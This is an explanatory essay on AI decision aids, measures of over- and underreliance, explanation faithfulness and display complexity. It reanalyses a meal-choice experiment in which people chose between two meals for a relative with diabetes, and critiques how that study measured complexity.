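# AI performance charts that do not explain the model: complexity and overreliance

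## Showing how well an AI does and showing how it decides

An AI decision aid is a computer program that advises a person on a choice but leaves the decision to them. Such programs exist for medical diagnosis, lending, bail and hiring, where legal and ethical concerns often rule out full automation. Many show more than the advice, such as a bar chart of the program's past hits and misses, a percentage for how sure it is, or a picture with the supposedly important parts coloured in. Researchers who design such pictures have mostly wanted to raise trust. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, trace that aim to an assumption that people would be slow to adopt AI. In their own recent work, they have instead met doctors who accepted a model's predictions without question, including some that the research team knew to be wrong.

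As a running example, a cook is choosing dinner for a relative with type 2 diabetes. A screen shows photographs of two meals. Meal 1 is baked fish with a small potato and a bread roll. Meal 2 is chicken in a dark glaze with lentils and salad. The better meal is the one that will keep blood sugar steadier, and an AI model that has processed both photographs recommends Meal 2. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) ran an experiment on choices of this kind. *Engaging with AI*, their paper, is the source of the claim that a chart of an AI's past performance can lead people to follow the AI when it is wrong.

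### Trust, reliance and explanation

The dinner choice is an AI-assisted decision, in which a person sees an AI's advice and then decides whether to follow it. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys experiments on such decisions.

Trust is an attitude, roughly the belief that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. The cook might doubt the AI and still take Meal 2 because there is no time to look up lentils. So if users report more trust in a questionnaire, researchers still have to look at their choices to establish whether they follow the advice more often.

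If the dark glaze is mostly sugar and Meal 1 is the better choice, a cook who takes Meal 2 on the AI's recommendation has over-relied on it. Overreliance means following an AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting the advice when it is right. Neither term describes how much someone follows an AI in general. A cook who accepts every recommendation from a very accurate model will usually choose well, but Raees and Papangelis would call that mere compliance, since the cook has not told good advice from bad.

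Interpretability is how well a person can learn how a model reaches its outputs. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) describes two ways to get it. A developer can choose a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules (for example, "reject the meal with the larger share of calories from carbohydrate"). Or the developer can keep a large neural network whose inner workings nobody can read, and add a separate technique that produces an explanation afterwards. That explanation is usually an approximation, which can leave out unusual cases or misdescribe what the network computed.

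A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and criticize researchers for often conflating the two. They argue that even when a model is advertised as interpretable by design, its developer still has to show that the explanation is faithful.

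An explanation can also be true about its subject without being faithful to the model, as *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes clear. Suppose this time that the glaze is harmless, and that a line under the AI's advice reads "Meal 2 has fewer fast-acting carbohydrates." A dietitian might agree, but the network could have chosen Meal 2 because green leaves accompanied the right answer in most of its training photographs. The line would then be correct about nutrition but wrong about how the network decided. A cook who believed it would expect good advice about the next plate of sweet rice topped with parsley, even though the parsley could mislead the network.

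Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful, because explanations simplify and so lose information. They suggest judging faithfulness by degree, so that an explanation can be faithful enough for a particular task or type of input.

### Five questions a user might have

Liao and Varshney describe an interview study with 20 designers, in which they and their collaborators gathered more than 50 questions that users ask about AI systems. The questions range from how the model works in general to what would happen if the input changed. Five of them are enough to classify the displays relevant to the claim about performance charts. The figures in the table are invented.

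| What the cook wants to know | A display that would help |
|---|---|
| How often is the AI right overall? | A bar chart: right on 16 of the last 20 pairs of meals |
| How often is it right on cases like this one? | The same record split by type of meal: 12 of 12 where the foods are in plain view, 4 of 8 where sauce or glaze covers them |
| How sure is it now? | "Meal 2, 80 percent" |
| What did it use? | The photograph of Meal 2 with the lentils and salad shaded dark and the chicken pale |
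| Is that what really drove the output? | The same photograph with the lentils and salad blanked out, and the AI's new choice beside it |

A cook who sees only the AI's overall record learns that it is right four times in five. The record split by whether the food is covered is more useful tonight, because the chicken is covered in glaze. On covered food the AI has done no better than chance, although that record includes only eight cases.

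The two records and the percentage concern whether the AI is likely to be right, while the shaded photograph and the blanked-out one concern how it reached its answer. Strictly, a performance display is a number or chart showing how often an AI has been right, either overall or on some kind of case. The two records fit that definition, but it is less clear whether the percentage does.

Some researchers use "explanation" for more than how a model decides. Liao and Varshney distinguish a narrow sense, which covers only the model's processes, from a broad sense, which also covers training data, performance and uncertainty. They prefer the broad sense for design work because users want all of this information, but their table of user questions still separates performance from explanations of the model's processes. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024)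 likewise treats confidence and accuracy as information that designers show in addition to explanations.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) argues, more radically, that whether a statement counts as an explanation depends on what the user needs, already knows and is trying to do, rather than being a property of the statement itself. This is partly right. A score of 16 out of 20 is a good answer for a cook who asks why anyone should listen to the program, but not for one who asks what was wrong with the fish. Interpretability, in the sense relevant to the claim about performance charts, concerns the second kind of question.

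### Displays that are hard to place

A confidence value is the AI's stated probability that its advice on the present case is right. Lai and colleagues group it with explanations of single predictions, since both concern the case at hand, and put accuracy with information about the model as a whole. Liao and Varshney instead classify confidence as performance information. If information is sorted by the question it answers for the user, confidence belongs with performance, because "80 percent" predicts whether the advice is right without explaining how the AI reached it. This prediction is useful only if the AI's record supports it, meaning that the AI is right on about 80 of every 100 occasions when it gives 80 percent. Lai and colleagues note that some deep networks are prone to overconfidence.

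The origin of a confidence value also matters. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, usually supplies the probability it computed for the category it chose. Chen and colleagues instead instructed a generative model to give a percentage along with its choice of meal, so the percentage is also generated text. They nonetheless count confidence values among the displays that offer interpretable reasoning, although a confidence value doesn't show how the model decided. This matters for the argument about performance charts, because if a bar chart misleads by leaving out the model's reasoning, a bare percentage should mislead too.

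A heatmap colours the parts of an input according to how much they supposedly mattered. One common method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records what the model does with each, and fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the model for similar inputs. The weights in that sum determine the colours. Jacovi and Goldberg treat the heatmap as a testable claim. Erasing the dark regions should change the model's advice, and erasing the pale ones should not. This test assumes that each part contributes independently, but the bread roll may count against Meal 1 only because there is also potato on the plate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a blunter check, under which a method explains nothing about the model if it gives the same output after someone randomises the model's internal weights.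 A heatmap is an explanation to the degree that it passes such tests, and until someone runs them, a user can say only that it looks like an explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also invent a heatmap for text that is useful but unfaithful to the model. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this map because highlighted punctuation looks suspicious, but the map misrepresents what the model used. It works as a confidence display, since it helps users judge whether the model is right. Better decisions with a display therefore do not prove that the display is faithful.

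Even a faithful heatmap may not answer the user's question. *Questioning the AI* (2020) found in its interviews that questions about a particular output came up mostly after a surprise, and usually meant "why not the answer I expected?" Designers of text systems found that highlighted keywords could not explain an error. Dark shading on the lentils likewise doesn't answer the cook's question about the fish.

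Chen and colleagues tested a different kind of display, a "visual explanation" that marks and names the foods in each photograph. The cook can see what the system recognised, which is useful if it has mistaken lentils for rice. But the picture doesn't show which food decided the choice, so it only looks like an explanation of the decision.

A gallery of similar past cases may or may not explain a model, depending on how the model works. Marai and colleagues describe a "digital twin", a model that makes predictions about a patient's treatment and displays a gallery of the most similar patients. The model works by finding and using groups of similar patients, so the gallery is an explanation because it shows part of the real mechanism.

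If a neural network doesn't use past cases when it gives advice, the same gallery is only an after-the-fact comparison. Designers often choose past cases that are close to the current one in the network's internal representation of the inputs, which ties the gallery loosely to the model. Mohseni et al. (2018), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, call displays of this type "what-else" explanations because they show similar inputs that get the same or similar outputs. The cook sees a pattern in what the model does but has to guess at the cause. If the designers also print under each past meal whether the AI's advice was right, the gallery becomes a performance display, showing the AI's track record on similar cases. With the same layout, a gallery can show how the AI decides or how well it does, depending on how the designers chose the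 cases and what they printed underneath.

A language model can write out reasons for its answer, and software can draw those reasons as a graph, with arrows leading from a bread roll to fast-acting starch, then to a rise in blood sugar, and then to Meal 2. The graph shows the order of ideas in the text, even though it looks like a wiring diagram. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says that an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive while missing the intermediate computations that influenced the output. Researchers have several tests of whether an explanation is faithful to those computations, but the tests rest on different assumptions and can produce different results, so faithfulness remains an open problem.

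*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) extends the same concern to models that take images, and addresses it through systematic intervention rather than readers' satisfaction. In the dinner photographs, for example, one could replace the bread roll with a second helping of fish and run the model again. If the advice stays the same, the bread was not needed for it. If the new reasons still mention bread, they did not come from the photograph. Without a test like this, the graph also only looks like an explanation.

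### The claim in four steps

Chen and colleagues write of the performance chart that it "may introduce additional complexity without direct model interpretability", and they think this a likely cause of greater reliance on the AI, its mistakes included. Taken apart, the claim runs:

1. The display adds complexity.
2. It does not show how the model reasons.
3. Users therefore rely more on the AI.
4. They do so even when it is wrong.

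The hedges are the paper's, and the sentence interprets what was observed rather than reporting a separate finding. A chart of hits and misses leaves out the model's reasoning by definition, so that claim needs no experiment. The claim that the chart adds complexity is more open to doubt, because it depends on whether one counts the items on the screen or the effort of making sense of them.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that performance charts lead to overreliance because they are complex and don't explain the model. People might rely on an AI more after seeing its record because the record is good, not because the chart is complex or lacks reasons, and a poor record might make them rely on it less. Relying on an AI more is also not necessarily overreliance. A cook who starts following the AI instead of ignoring it benefits when it is right and loses out when it is wrong, so evidence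 of overreliance has to come from the evenings when it is wrong.

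## What counts as relying too much, and what an overall score can tell a user

Suppose an AI recommends chicken when fish would have been better, and the cook serves the chicken. The cook may have chosen chicken before seeing the recommendation, in which case the AI only failed to prevent a mistake. But if the cook first chose fish and then switched because of the recommendation, the AI caused the mistake. A researcher who records only the final choice can't distinguish these cases.

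Most experimenters therefore ask participants for an answer both before and after they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible outcomes. Researchers disagree about which of these count as overreliance.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is agreement with wrong advice, the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. Ten of the 22 experiments use it. It doesn't require an initial answer from people, so it also works in studies that show the advice from the start. But it also counts people who would have chosen the same wrong answer without the advice.

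Schemmer and colleagues proposed a stricter method in 2023, which another ten of the experiments use. They count a decision only if either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both. The reason, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, is that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes out the two resulting ratios, which in words are:

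$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers changed to match right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

Relative AI reliance measures how often people switch from a wrong answer to right advice. Relative self-reliance measures how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong, so one minus this value is the rate of overreliance in the strict sense. Higher is better for both measures, and one can change without the other. The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance.

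Final accuracy, the share of final answers that are right, is the most common measure, reported in 16 of the 22 experiments. The two remaining experiments in the review sort outcomes by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Their term for correcting a mistake on the AI's advice is "beneficial over-reliance", although a person who does this has not followed any wrong advice.

### The meal choices, counted

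In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 108 people each chose between two meals 20 times. They answered first alone, then with only the AI's recommendation, and then with one of six displays added. The paper reports how many answers were right and wrong before and after the AI's recommendation, all before any display appeared. The table below lists these counts by outcome, with the name that each of the two main approaches gives each outcome.

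| First answer | AI's advice | Last answer | Decisions | By agreement | By Schemmer and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | right | 109 | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 94 | overreliance | overreliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | 19 | appropriate | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 264 | overreliance | not counted |
| wrong | right | right | 200 | appropriate | correct AI reliance |
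| wrong | right | wrong | 281 | underreliance | underreliance |
| right | right | right | 1,131 | appropriate | not counted |
| right | right | wrong | 62 | underreliance | not counted |

Participants ended up agreeing with the AI on 78.2 percent of the 2,160 decisions, close to the 77.5 percent on which the AI was right. Their final accuracy was only 67.5 percent, ten points below what they would have scored by copying the AI. They rejected about as many recommendations as they should have, but 343 of the 471 they rejected were right. The agreement rate alone therefore makes their reliance look better matched to the AI's accuracy than it was.

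*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that people can follow an AI's advice equally often and still differ widely in accuracy. If an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, they could be right every time, if they reject exactly the bad advice, or only a third of the time, if all the advice they reject is good.

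The advice was wrong in 486 decisions, and participants' final answers agreed with it in 358 of them (74 percent), but in 264 of those the participant had already chosen the wrong meal. A stricter count includes only the 203 decisions in which participants were right before they saw the wrong advice, and they abandoned the right answer in 94 of these (46 percent). The advice was right in the other 1,674 decisions. Participants had initially been wrong in 481 of those, and they corrected their answer in 200 (42 percent). Overreliance and underreliance were therefore both present before any display appeared. Underreliance led to more wrong answers, since participants kept 281 wrong answers despite good advice and abandoned 94 right answers after bad advice.

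Participants switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, whereas people who could tell good advice from bad would switch more often when it was right. The gap of just under five percentage points is small enough to be chance, but the two rates show no sign that participants could tell the difference.

The stricter count also has a weakness, because it leaves out the 1,476 decisions in which the first answer and the advice agreed. In 264 of these, both were wrong. Some participants might have corrected themselves if the AI had not endorsed their mistake, and neither ratio would count that harm. In 81 of the 1,476 decisions, participants switched away from an answer that the AI had endorsed. Those changes can't be reliance and are presumably slips or second thoughts, which probably also explain a few of the switches towards the AI.

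For the claim about performance charts, Chen and colleagues use a measure they call reliance calibration, which compares how far users follow the AI when it is right with how far they follow it when it is wrong. If this means the gap between two agreement rates, it has the same problem as agreement, because it includes answers that users had already reached themselves. Participants would then count as better calibrated before they saw the AI's recommendation than after. Their first answers matched 71 percent of right advice and 58 percent of wrong advice, a gap of 13 points. After the bare recommendation, they agreed with 80 percent of right advice and 74 percent of wrong advice, a gap of 6 points.

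Final accuracy avoids these disputes over labels, and it is what matters to the relative with diabetes. Participants' accuracy rose from 64.6 to 67.5 percent, but that doesn't show how they improved. Schoeffer and colleagues, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, point out that two interventions can raise accuracy by the same amount, one by getting people to follow the AI more and the other by getting them to follow it less. They also find that when people cannot tell right advice from wrong, "blindly" following more of it still raises expected accuracy.

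### What an overall score justifies

A chart of these results would show roughly "AI 78 percent, you 65 percent". A user with no other way to judge who is right in a given case should then follow the AI every time.

Users need to know who is right more often when they and the AI disagree. The chart doesn't show this, but it follows from the overall scores. With only two meals to choose from, exactly one side is right in any disagreement. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases add equally to both scores. The difference between the scores therefore comes entirely from the disagreements, and whoever has the better overall score must also be right in most of them. In the meal study, the AI was right 1,674 times and the participants' first answers were right 1,396 times, a difference of 278. In the 684 disagreements, the AI was right 481 times and the participants 203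 times, which is also a difference of 278.

If participants had followed the AI in every disagreement, their accuracy would have risen from 64.6 to 77.5 percent. They would also have abandoned all 203 right answers, an overreliance rate of 100 percent. They had a financial reason to do this, since Chen and colleagues paid a one-dollar bonus for accuracy above 75 percent, which the AI exceeded on average and the participants did not.

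A milder push has the same two effects. Suppose a chart persuaded participants to switch in 70 percent of disagreements, whether the AI was right or wrong, and changed nothing else. Overreliance would rise from 46 to 70 percent, and accuracy would rise from 67.5 to about 72 percent. This could happen without anyone misreading the chart or finding it too much to take in. The results for the performance chart are at least compatible with this pattern. Accuracy improved with borderline significance (p = 0.092), while reliance calibration fell slightly, but not significantly.

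Whether this counts as a failure depends on how one judges the user's reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance. Under an outcome-graded measure, users overrely whenever they follow advice that turns out to be wrong. Under a strategy-graded measure, they overrely only if they follow the AI when they could be expected to do better on their own. The meal study uses an outcome-graded measure, so the overreliance it reports includes errors users made when following the AI was the sensible choice.

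Grading users by outcome holds them responsible for something they could not know when they decided, while grading them by strategy excuses a user who never looks at the food. Fok and Weld ask whether an AI that far outperforms people should operate alone, since a person who accepts everything is hardly overseeing it. The always-follow rule is the best that an overall score can support for a user who knows nothing else, but it should not be treated as the aim of a good display.

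How much better a user could do depends on what the overall score averages over. In an invented example of 400 dinners, 300 are ordinary plates whose foods are easy to see, and 100 are mixed dishes, such as stews. The AI is right on 90 percent of the ordinary plates and 40 percent of the mixed dishes, and the cook is right on 65 percent of each.

- The AI's overall score is 270 + 40 = 310 out of 400, or 77.5 percent. A cook who sees only this figure should always follow the AI, and will also score 77.5 percent.
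- A cook who sees the scores by type should follow the AI on ordinary plates and ignore it on mixed ones. That gives 270 + 65 = 335 out of 400, or 83.75 percent.

The AI and the cook are no more capable in the second case. The extra 25 good dinners come entirely from the cook knowing when to stop following the AI. This gain depends on the split between the types being real, with enough past cases of each type to establish it.

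Users who can tell when they are guessing can use an overall score to do better than they would by following the AI every time. A cook who has read the label on the glaze and is nearly certain about the sugar should overrule an AI that is right 78 percent of the time, but a cook who is unsure should follow it. The cook in the example has the same 65 percent chance of being right on every plate and can't tell when she is guessing, so the example may understate how useful the overall score is in practice.

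### Willingness to follow and ability to choose

The measures so far mix up two things: how willing a person is to follow the AI, and how well the person picks the occasions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate them. They treat the person's own first answer and the AI's advice as two recommendations, and the final decision as a choice between them. The reliance level is then the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when the two differ:

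$$\gamma = \Pr[\text{final decision} = \text{AI's advice} \mid \text{AI's advice} \neq \text{own first answer}]$$

They compare a real person's average score, $B$, with three scores for an ideally rational one:

- The baseline, $R_\varnothing$, is the better of two fixed rules, always following the AI and never following it.
- The benchmark, $R$, is the best expected score for someone who uses all the information in each case to judge which recommendation is more likely to be right.
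- The constrained benchmark, $R^m$, is the best expected score for someone who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but picks the occasions perfectly.

The distance from baseline to benchmark, $\Delta = R - R_\varnothing$, is the most that a person and an AI can gain by working together. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}$$

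Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, while discrimination loss comes from following it at the wrong times. In the invented example, the baseline is 77.5 percent and the benchmark for someone who can see the type of plate is 83.75 percent, so $\Delta$ is 6.25 points. The table compares four cooks, assuming that within each type of plate the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the cook's.

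| What the cook does in a disagreement | Follows the AI | Accuracy | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 100% | 77.5% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Never follows | 0% | 65% | 3.0 | 0 |
| Follows on ordinary plates only | 68% | 83.75% | 0 | 0 |
| Follows equally often, but at random | 68% | 73.5% | 0 | 1.6 |

The cook who follows the AI at random relies on it exactly the right amount, but does worse than the cook who follows it blindly. Even the best cook gives up a right answer in a third of the cases where the AI's advice is wrong, because the AI is occasionally wrong about ordinary plates too. A measure based on outcomes would record this as 33 percent overreliance, even though the cook could not have decided better.

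Guo and colleagues define overreliance as relying on the AI more than the rational decision-maker would, and underreliance as relying on it less. In the meal study, participants followed the AI in 294 of 684 disagreements, or 43 percent. Someone who knew only the AI's overall record should have followed it in all of them, and someone who knew every answer in advance would have followed it in 70 percent. By this definition, the participants almost certainly under-relied on the AI, although Chen and colleagues take the same counts as evidence of overreliance. Guo and colleagues note this kind of contradiction in earlier research, where teams do worse than the AI alone but researchers attribute most of the loss to people accepting bad advice.

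They also reanalysed three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people answer questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original paper suggested that explanations brought no benefit because they made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more than they ideally should have, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a display that only lowered their trust would have addressed the smaller problem.

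Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by considering human judgments as well as the AI's advice. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those who saw a heatmap, but a smaller discrimination loss. This is surprising because the accuracy figure was the same for every review. Guo and colleagues suggest that the figure, unlike the heatmap, conveyed something about how the AI's advice relates to the truth. Participants may also have weighed it against their own certainty.

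An overall reliance score can rise without any measurable improvement in users' ability to tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and by 3.8 points with another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 percent) than without them (40.0 percent), and the effect of explanations on how often participants followed the AI did not differ between right and wrong advice.

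*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people worked on logic questions and estimated quantities from images. A standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words and advice that only implied its answer each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. A lower overreliance rate therefore doesn't prove that a display helped people catch errors, because they may only have become warier of all advice.

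*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) found both errors among doctors who made diagnoses with a simulated AI. The doctors accepted 26 percent of its misdiagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent otherwise. The paper's definitions differ slightly from Schemmer and colleagues'. With more than two possible diagnoses, a doctor can switch from one wrong answer to the AI's different wrong answer. Srinivasan and Thomason count this as overreliance, but Schemmer and colleagues' stricter ratio leaves it out.

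The framework assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI's, so it does not fit estimates such as grams of carbohydrate, where a cook could settle on a number in between. It also requires a trustworthy benchmark. When every case is unique, a benchmark computed from the observed data is too high, because the imaginary rational person in effect knows the answers. Guo and colleagues used this higher benchmark in their main analyses and report reaching the same conclusions with a more cautious one that groups similar cases.

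Every measure that needs a first answer also has a practical problem, because asking for one may change how people use the advice. In the third reanalysis, of an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues (2021) on predicting re-arrest, participants who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw it at once. A cook who glances at a phone in the kitchen will seldom answer first, so these measures may not reflect how the cook would use the advice.

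### How many decisions a comparison needs

Overreliance in the strict sense can show itself only when a person starts out right and the AI is wrong. That happened in 203 of the 2,160 decisions in the meal study. Spread evenly over six displays, this is about 34 decisions per display, or fewer than two per participant. For a rate of 46 percent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{34}} \approx 0.085,$$

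or close to 9 percentage points. The usual 95 percent margin would be about 17 points in either direction, so the true rate for one display could plausibly be 30 percent or 60 percent.

Comparing two displays is harder still. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 46 to 56 percent, at the customary 5 percent significance level, a study needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.46 \times 0.54 + 0.56 \times 0.44)}{0.10^2} \approx 390$$

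informative decisions for each display. At the rate at which they arose in the meal study, that means over 200 participants per display, where Chen and colleagues had 18. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average, and that is for a whole experiment.

These figures treat every decision as independent, but someone who gave in to the AI once is more likely to do so again. If the correlation between a person's answers is $\rho$ and each person contributes $m$ informative decisions, the required number of decisions is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With an assumed correlation of 0.2 and about two decisions each, 390 becomes roughly 460. Asking the same 18 people more questions would not solve the problem, because at that correlation their answers could never provide more information than 90 independent decisions.

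Chen and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 18 people per condition, assuming an effect of r = 0.60, which is large by the usual conventions. They also compared the same people before and after a display appeared, which removes some noise and requires fewer decisions than comparing groups. Even so, a 10-point change in 34 decisions is only three or four answers. If five people changed towards the AI's wrong advice and two changed away from it, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 45 percent of the time. A slight, non-significant fall in reliance calibration among 18 people is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the performance chart did harm.

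## What makes a display too complex

The performance chart in Chen and colleagues' meal study had four bars, one each for the AI's right and wrong answers and the user's right and wrong answers. Whether that makes the chart complex depends on which of several meanings of "complex" one uses.

| Meaning of "complex" | How to find out | The four-bar chart |
|---|---|---|
| Many elements on the screen | Count the bars, words or numbers | Four bars and their labels |
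| Many visual units to hold in mind | Count the shapes or groups that people see | Perhaps two, a pair of bars for the AI and a pair for the user |
| A lot of effort to take in | Time people, or ask them | Unknown without an experiment |
| A lot of inference before a decision | Write out the steps from the display to the choice | Several steps |

Information load is the amount of material in a display, however researchers count it. Cognitive load is the mental effort a person spends on a task. A display can be low in one and high in the other.

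A cook can see at a glance that the AI's bar for right answers is taller than hers. To use this tonight, she has to realise that whoever has the better score is usually right when the two disagree. She then has to judge whether chicken in a dark glaze is a typical case for the AI, and how far to trust her own hunch about the sugar. The sentence "The glaze on Meal 2 is mostly sugar" has eight words and the chart has only four bars, but the sentence leaves her almost nothing to work out.

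### The Explanation Information Load

Chen and colleagues measured complexity with an index they call the Explanation Information Load, or EIL. They count the elements in a display and take the logarithm. For the chart, the formula is

$$\text{EIL}_{\text{chart}} = \log_2(N_{\text{chart}}) + I_{\text{image}},$$

where $N_{\text{chart}}$ is the number of bars and $I_{\text{image}}$ is the information in the two meal photographs. All six displays came with the photographs, so Chen and colleagues drop that term when they compare them. The chart's load should then be $\log_2(4) = 2$, but the published value is 0.602, which is $\log_{10}(4)$. If all the published values are base-10 logarithms, multiplying them by 3.32 gives the values that the formulas call for.

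| Display | What the index counts | Published EIL | In base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the AI | Length of the questions | 1.965 | 6.53 |
| Foods marked and named in the photographs | Marked areas and length of labels | 1.749 | 5.81 |
| Written explanation | Length of the text | 1.520 | 5.05 |
| Confidence levels that the user enters | Inputs times levels | 1.204 | 4.00 |
| Confidence values for the AI and the user | Number of values | 0.602 | 2.00 |
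| Performance chart | Number of bars | 0.602 | 2.00 |

The choice of base doesn't affect the order, and in either base the performance chart ties for the lowest load of the six. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the chart added complexity. Chen and colleagues partly attribute the chart's weak effect on accuracy to "high information density", but they also class it among the displays meant to reduce complexity and, in their conclusion, describe it as low in cognitive load.

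A bigger problem is that the chart and the confidence values have the same score. Accuracy and reliance calibration both rose significantly among participants who saw confidence values, but neither did among those who saw the chart. If that difference is real, something other than the score must explain it.

The tie may result from how the values were counted. Participants saw two confidence values, one for the AI and one for themselves, which would give 0.301 in base 10, but the published 0.602 requires four. With two values, the chart would have the higher load of the pair, but still a much lower load than the written explanation, the marked photographs or the questions.

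The score also depends on how the text is grouped. The formula adds the logarithms of separate questions, so three questions of ten words each would score 3.0 in base 10, while the logarithm of their total length would be only about 1.5. The published value for the questions fits a total length of about 92 words. If it were a sum of separate logarithms, the questions would have to be four or five words long each.

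Chen and colleagues base the index on information theory, in which $\log_2 N$ is the information gained by learning which of $N$ equally likely possibilities is true. But the cook reads all four bars, so they are not four possibilities. On a chart of 20 past decisions, the AI's two bars must add up to 20 and so must the user's, which leaves two independent numbers between 0 and 20. If every value were equally likely, the chart would carry $2\log_2(21) \approx 8.8$ bits, and two percentages from 0 to 100 would carry $2\log_2(101) \approx 13.3$ bits. These figures measure effort no better than the index does, since hardly anyone finds "80 percent" harder to read than a bar chart. But they follow from the theory, while the published index is closer to a plain count of parts.

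The index counts parts, so it leaves out most of what could make a chart hard to use. If text length is measured in words, a bar counts as much as a word, and "Choose the lentil dish" has the same load as the whole performance chart. A chart on which the AI leads by 18 to 9 has the same load as one on which it leads by 14 to 13, although the second is much harder to act on. The index also omits whether the user has seen a similar chart before and how many steps the user must take to get from the chart to a choice.

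The participants' own ratings are the only direct evidence that the chart was difficult. On a scale from 1 (very complex) to 7 (very simple), the chart group's average fell from 5.3 to 4.1 according to the paper's table, but the text reports this result for the group that got questions from the AI. The first rating was also of whichever AI the participants normally used, so the two ratings were of different systems.

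### What people see in a graph

A better count would start from how people read. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, in *COGAM* (2020), tried to build one for explanations of a model that predicts house prices. They began with a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each feature of a house or its neighbourhood. A full display is a grid of line graphs, one curve per feature. A sparse linear model is simpler. It gives a single weight to each of the more important features and leaves out the rest, so a bar chart is enough to show it. COGAM is a hybrid that keeps the most informative curves and straightens or removes the others.

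Earlier research on graphs suggested that people break a curve into sections wherever it changes direction. A line that rises, falls and rises again has three such sections, which Abdul and colleagues call visual chunks. They define the cognitive load of a display as

$$\text{load} \propto c + \alpha\, l + \beta\, b,$$

where $c$ is the number of sections in the curved graphs, $l$ the number of straight-line graphs and $b$ the number of bars. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are there because a bar may take more or less effort than a section of a curve, and nobody can know how much without testing readers.

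Each of 305 people studied one of 27 versions of the house-price explanation, with 4, 8 or 12 features, and had to memorise it before moving on. The time they took was the measure of load. A statistical model based on the contents of the display and the reader's age and accuracy of recall accounted for 34 percent of the variation in the logarithm of reading time.

The count of chunks was based on a theory of graph reading, but it needed correcting once people had read the graphs. Reading times were longer with more curved graphs, but for a given number of curved graphs, they were slightly shorter with more sections. The number of sections and the number of graphs had mostly risen together in the experiment, so Abdul and colleagues merged the two into one estimate. They estimate that a section of a curve adds about 0.04 to the logarithm of reading time, a bar about 0.05 and a straight-line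 graph about 0.07. They suggest that readers take in several sections of a curve at once.

The smallest displays in this experiment had four features, shown as four bars in the simplest version. The performance chart in the meal study is about the same size. Its bars show counts of answers instead of weights in a model, so the reading times don't apply to it directly, but nothing in this way of counting suggests that four bars are hard to read.

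In a second experiment with 398 people, Abdul and colleagues compared the full set of curves, the simple bars and the hybrid. The full set took longest to read, and people remembered it least accurately. The hybrid did about as well as the simple bars on both measures. But participants' ratings of their mental effort averaged 5.8 out of 7 and did not differ significantly between the three groups. Abdul and colleagues suspect that memorising any of the displays was demanding enough to push the ratings towards the top of the scale. An experimenter who relied on these ratings alone would have missed the differences in reading time and recall.

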